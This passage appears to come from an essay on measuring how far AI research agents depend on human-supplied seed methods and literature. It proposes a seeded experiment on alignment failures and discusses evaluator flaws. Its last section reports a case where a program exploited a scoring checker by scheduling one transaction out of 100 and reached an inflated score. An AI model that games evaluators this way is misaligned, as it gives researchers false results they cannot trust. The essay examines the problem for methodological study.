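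Researchers can avoid the problem of forgetting by using results that appeared after a model's training ended. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) used 51 recent papers and checked their dates against the model's training data. Three chemistry PhD students broke each paper into its background, the ideas that inspired it, and its hypothesis. The system could largely recover the main innovation of many of the papers.

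The dates rule out that the model read the finished paper, but it could have read the earlier work the paper built on, or a talk or preprint that described the same idea. People who knew the answers also prepared the questions, and they may have included just the background that points to those answers. So this test removes one piece of the literature but still relies on humans to formulate the problem. It also stops working for newer models, which have probably read all 51 papers.

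The remaining option is to look for predecessors after a result appears, as specialists did when they found uncredited earlier work behind OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Finding a predecessor shows only that the model could have used it, and any search will miss some predecessors.

Comparing two independent searches for predecessors gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds predecessors for 20 results in a collection, another finds them for 15, and 10 results are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the results that have them. That would make about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so both missed about five. If both teams use the same search engine, they will tend to miss the same papers, and the true total will be higher than 30.

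### An experiment for safety research

The August comparison of runs with and without a researcher's idea varied one seed and gave every team the same literature survey. A larger experiment could vary the seed, the literature and the model together.

Agents would work on six alignment failures and submit a program. Given a description and some examples of a failure, the program would train a small model to stop it. The researchers would then run the program on four other failures the agents had never seen. The main score would be the headroom closed on those four.

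Each team of agents would begin with one of four seeds:

| Seed | What the agents receive | Score on the six known failures | Score on the four hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The task and the required format | – | – |
| Weak | Ordinary fine-tuning that helps a little | Low | Low |
| Strong | A good method that nobody has published | High | High |
| Misleading | A method fitted to the format of the known benchmarks | High | Low |

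The strong method has to be unpublished, because otherwise agents in the "no seed" condition might find it in the literature or remember it. The strong and misleading seeds should score equally on the known failures, so the agents cannot tell them apart by score alone.

Half of the teams would have an offline collection of papers and half would not, and none would have web access. Half would use an older model and half a newer one. Each of the 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions would have ten runs, for a total of 160, with a different division of the failures into known and hidden for each run. At the August rate of $4 per agent per hour, a run with five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and all 160 runs would cost about $154,000, excluding GPUs. Running the 40 unseeded teams for four times as long, to estimate the catch-up budget, would add about $115,000.

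If the scores of similar runs have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the difference between two seeds would have a standard error of 4.5 points within one combination of model and literature, and 2.2 points across all four. The experiment could therefore reliably detect an average effect of about 6 points, but an effect that appears in only one combination would have to be about 13 points to be detected reliably.

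Researchers should fix the analysis before they see any results. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari did much of this in the radio study. They sealed the prompt, declared the runs and success criteria in advance, and kept a separate set of traces hidden until every search had finished.

Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result on the hidden failures | What it would suggest |
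|---|---|
| The strong seed stays ahead even when unseeded teams get four times as long | Strong dependence on the seed |
| The misleading seed finishes below no seed | Agents keep the flaws they start with |
| All four finish about level, and the winners are no closer to their seeds than unseeded winners are | Little dependence on the starting method |
| The strong seed helps only teams without papers | The literature can replace the seed |
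| The strong seed helps only the older model | Dependence is shrinking as models improve |

The fourth result is easy to mistake for independence. Suppose that, without papers, unseeded teams close 30% of the headroom and teams with the strong seed close 60%. With papers, the figures are 55% and 62%. An experiment that gave every team the papers, as the August one did, would find a seed effect of only 7 points, and a reader might conclude that agents hardly need human input. The full design would show that they need either the seed or the papers, both of which are human work.

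The last result would also have two explanations, because a newer model may reason better but has usually been trained on more recent papers too. Comparing two models with different abilities and the same training cutoff would separate these explanations, if a company were willing to provide such models. Even then, all the agents would have been trained on human work, so the experiment could measure dependence on particular seeds but not on human knowledge as a whole.

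### When nobody trusts the evaluator

All of this depends on scoring the hidden failures correctly. Oved and colleagues found that scoring can go badly wrong even on an ordinary programming task. Candidates had to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 were included. One program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

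Only two of that method's 40 runs used this trick. A study with ten of those runs would have had a 56% chance of missing it, so more runs can expose a bad evaluator. But the researchers could recognise the trick because the score was absurdly high and checking it only required counting to 100. Another method's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads, and its score was only modestly better than a valid program's, so the result looks just like progress.

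A seed containing such a trick would have a large removal effect and a long catch-up budget, so it would appear very valuable. In the proposed experiment, a flaw shared by the known and hidden benchmarks would make the misleading seed look as good as the strong one. Structural distance doesn't depend on the evaluator, but it can't show whether a method that moved far from its seed became better or worse.

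Nobody has an evaluator that could settle questions such as whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers could instead run the experiment on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest for testing oversight. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how much a flawed evaluator distorts each measure. But people would still have to judge whether the problems that experts can already solve are similar enough to the ones that nobody can.
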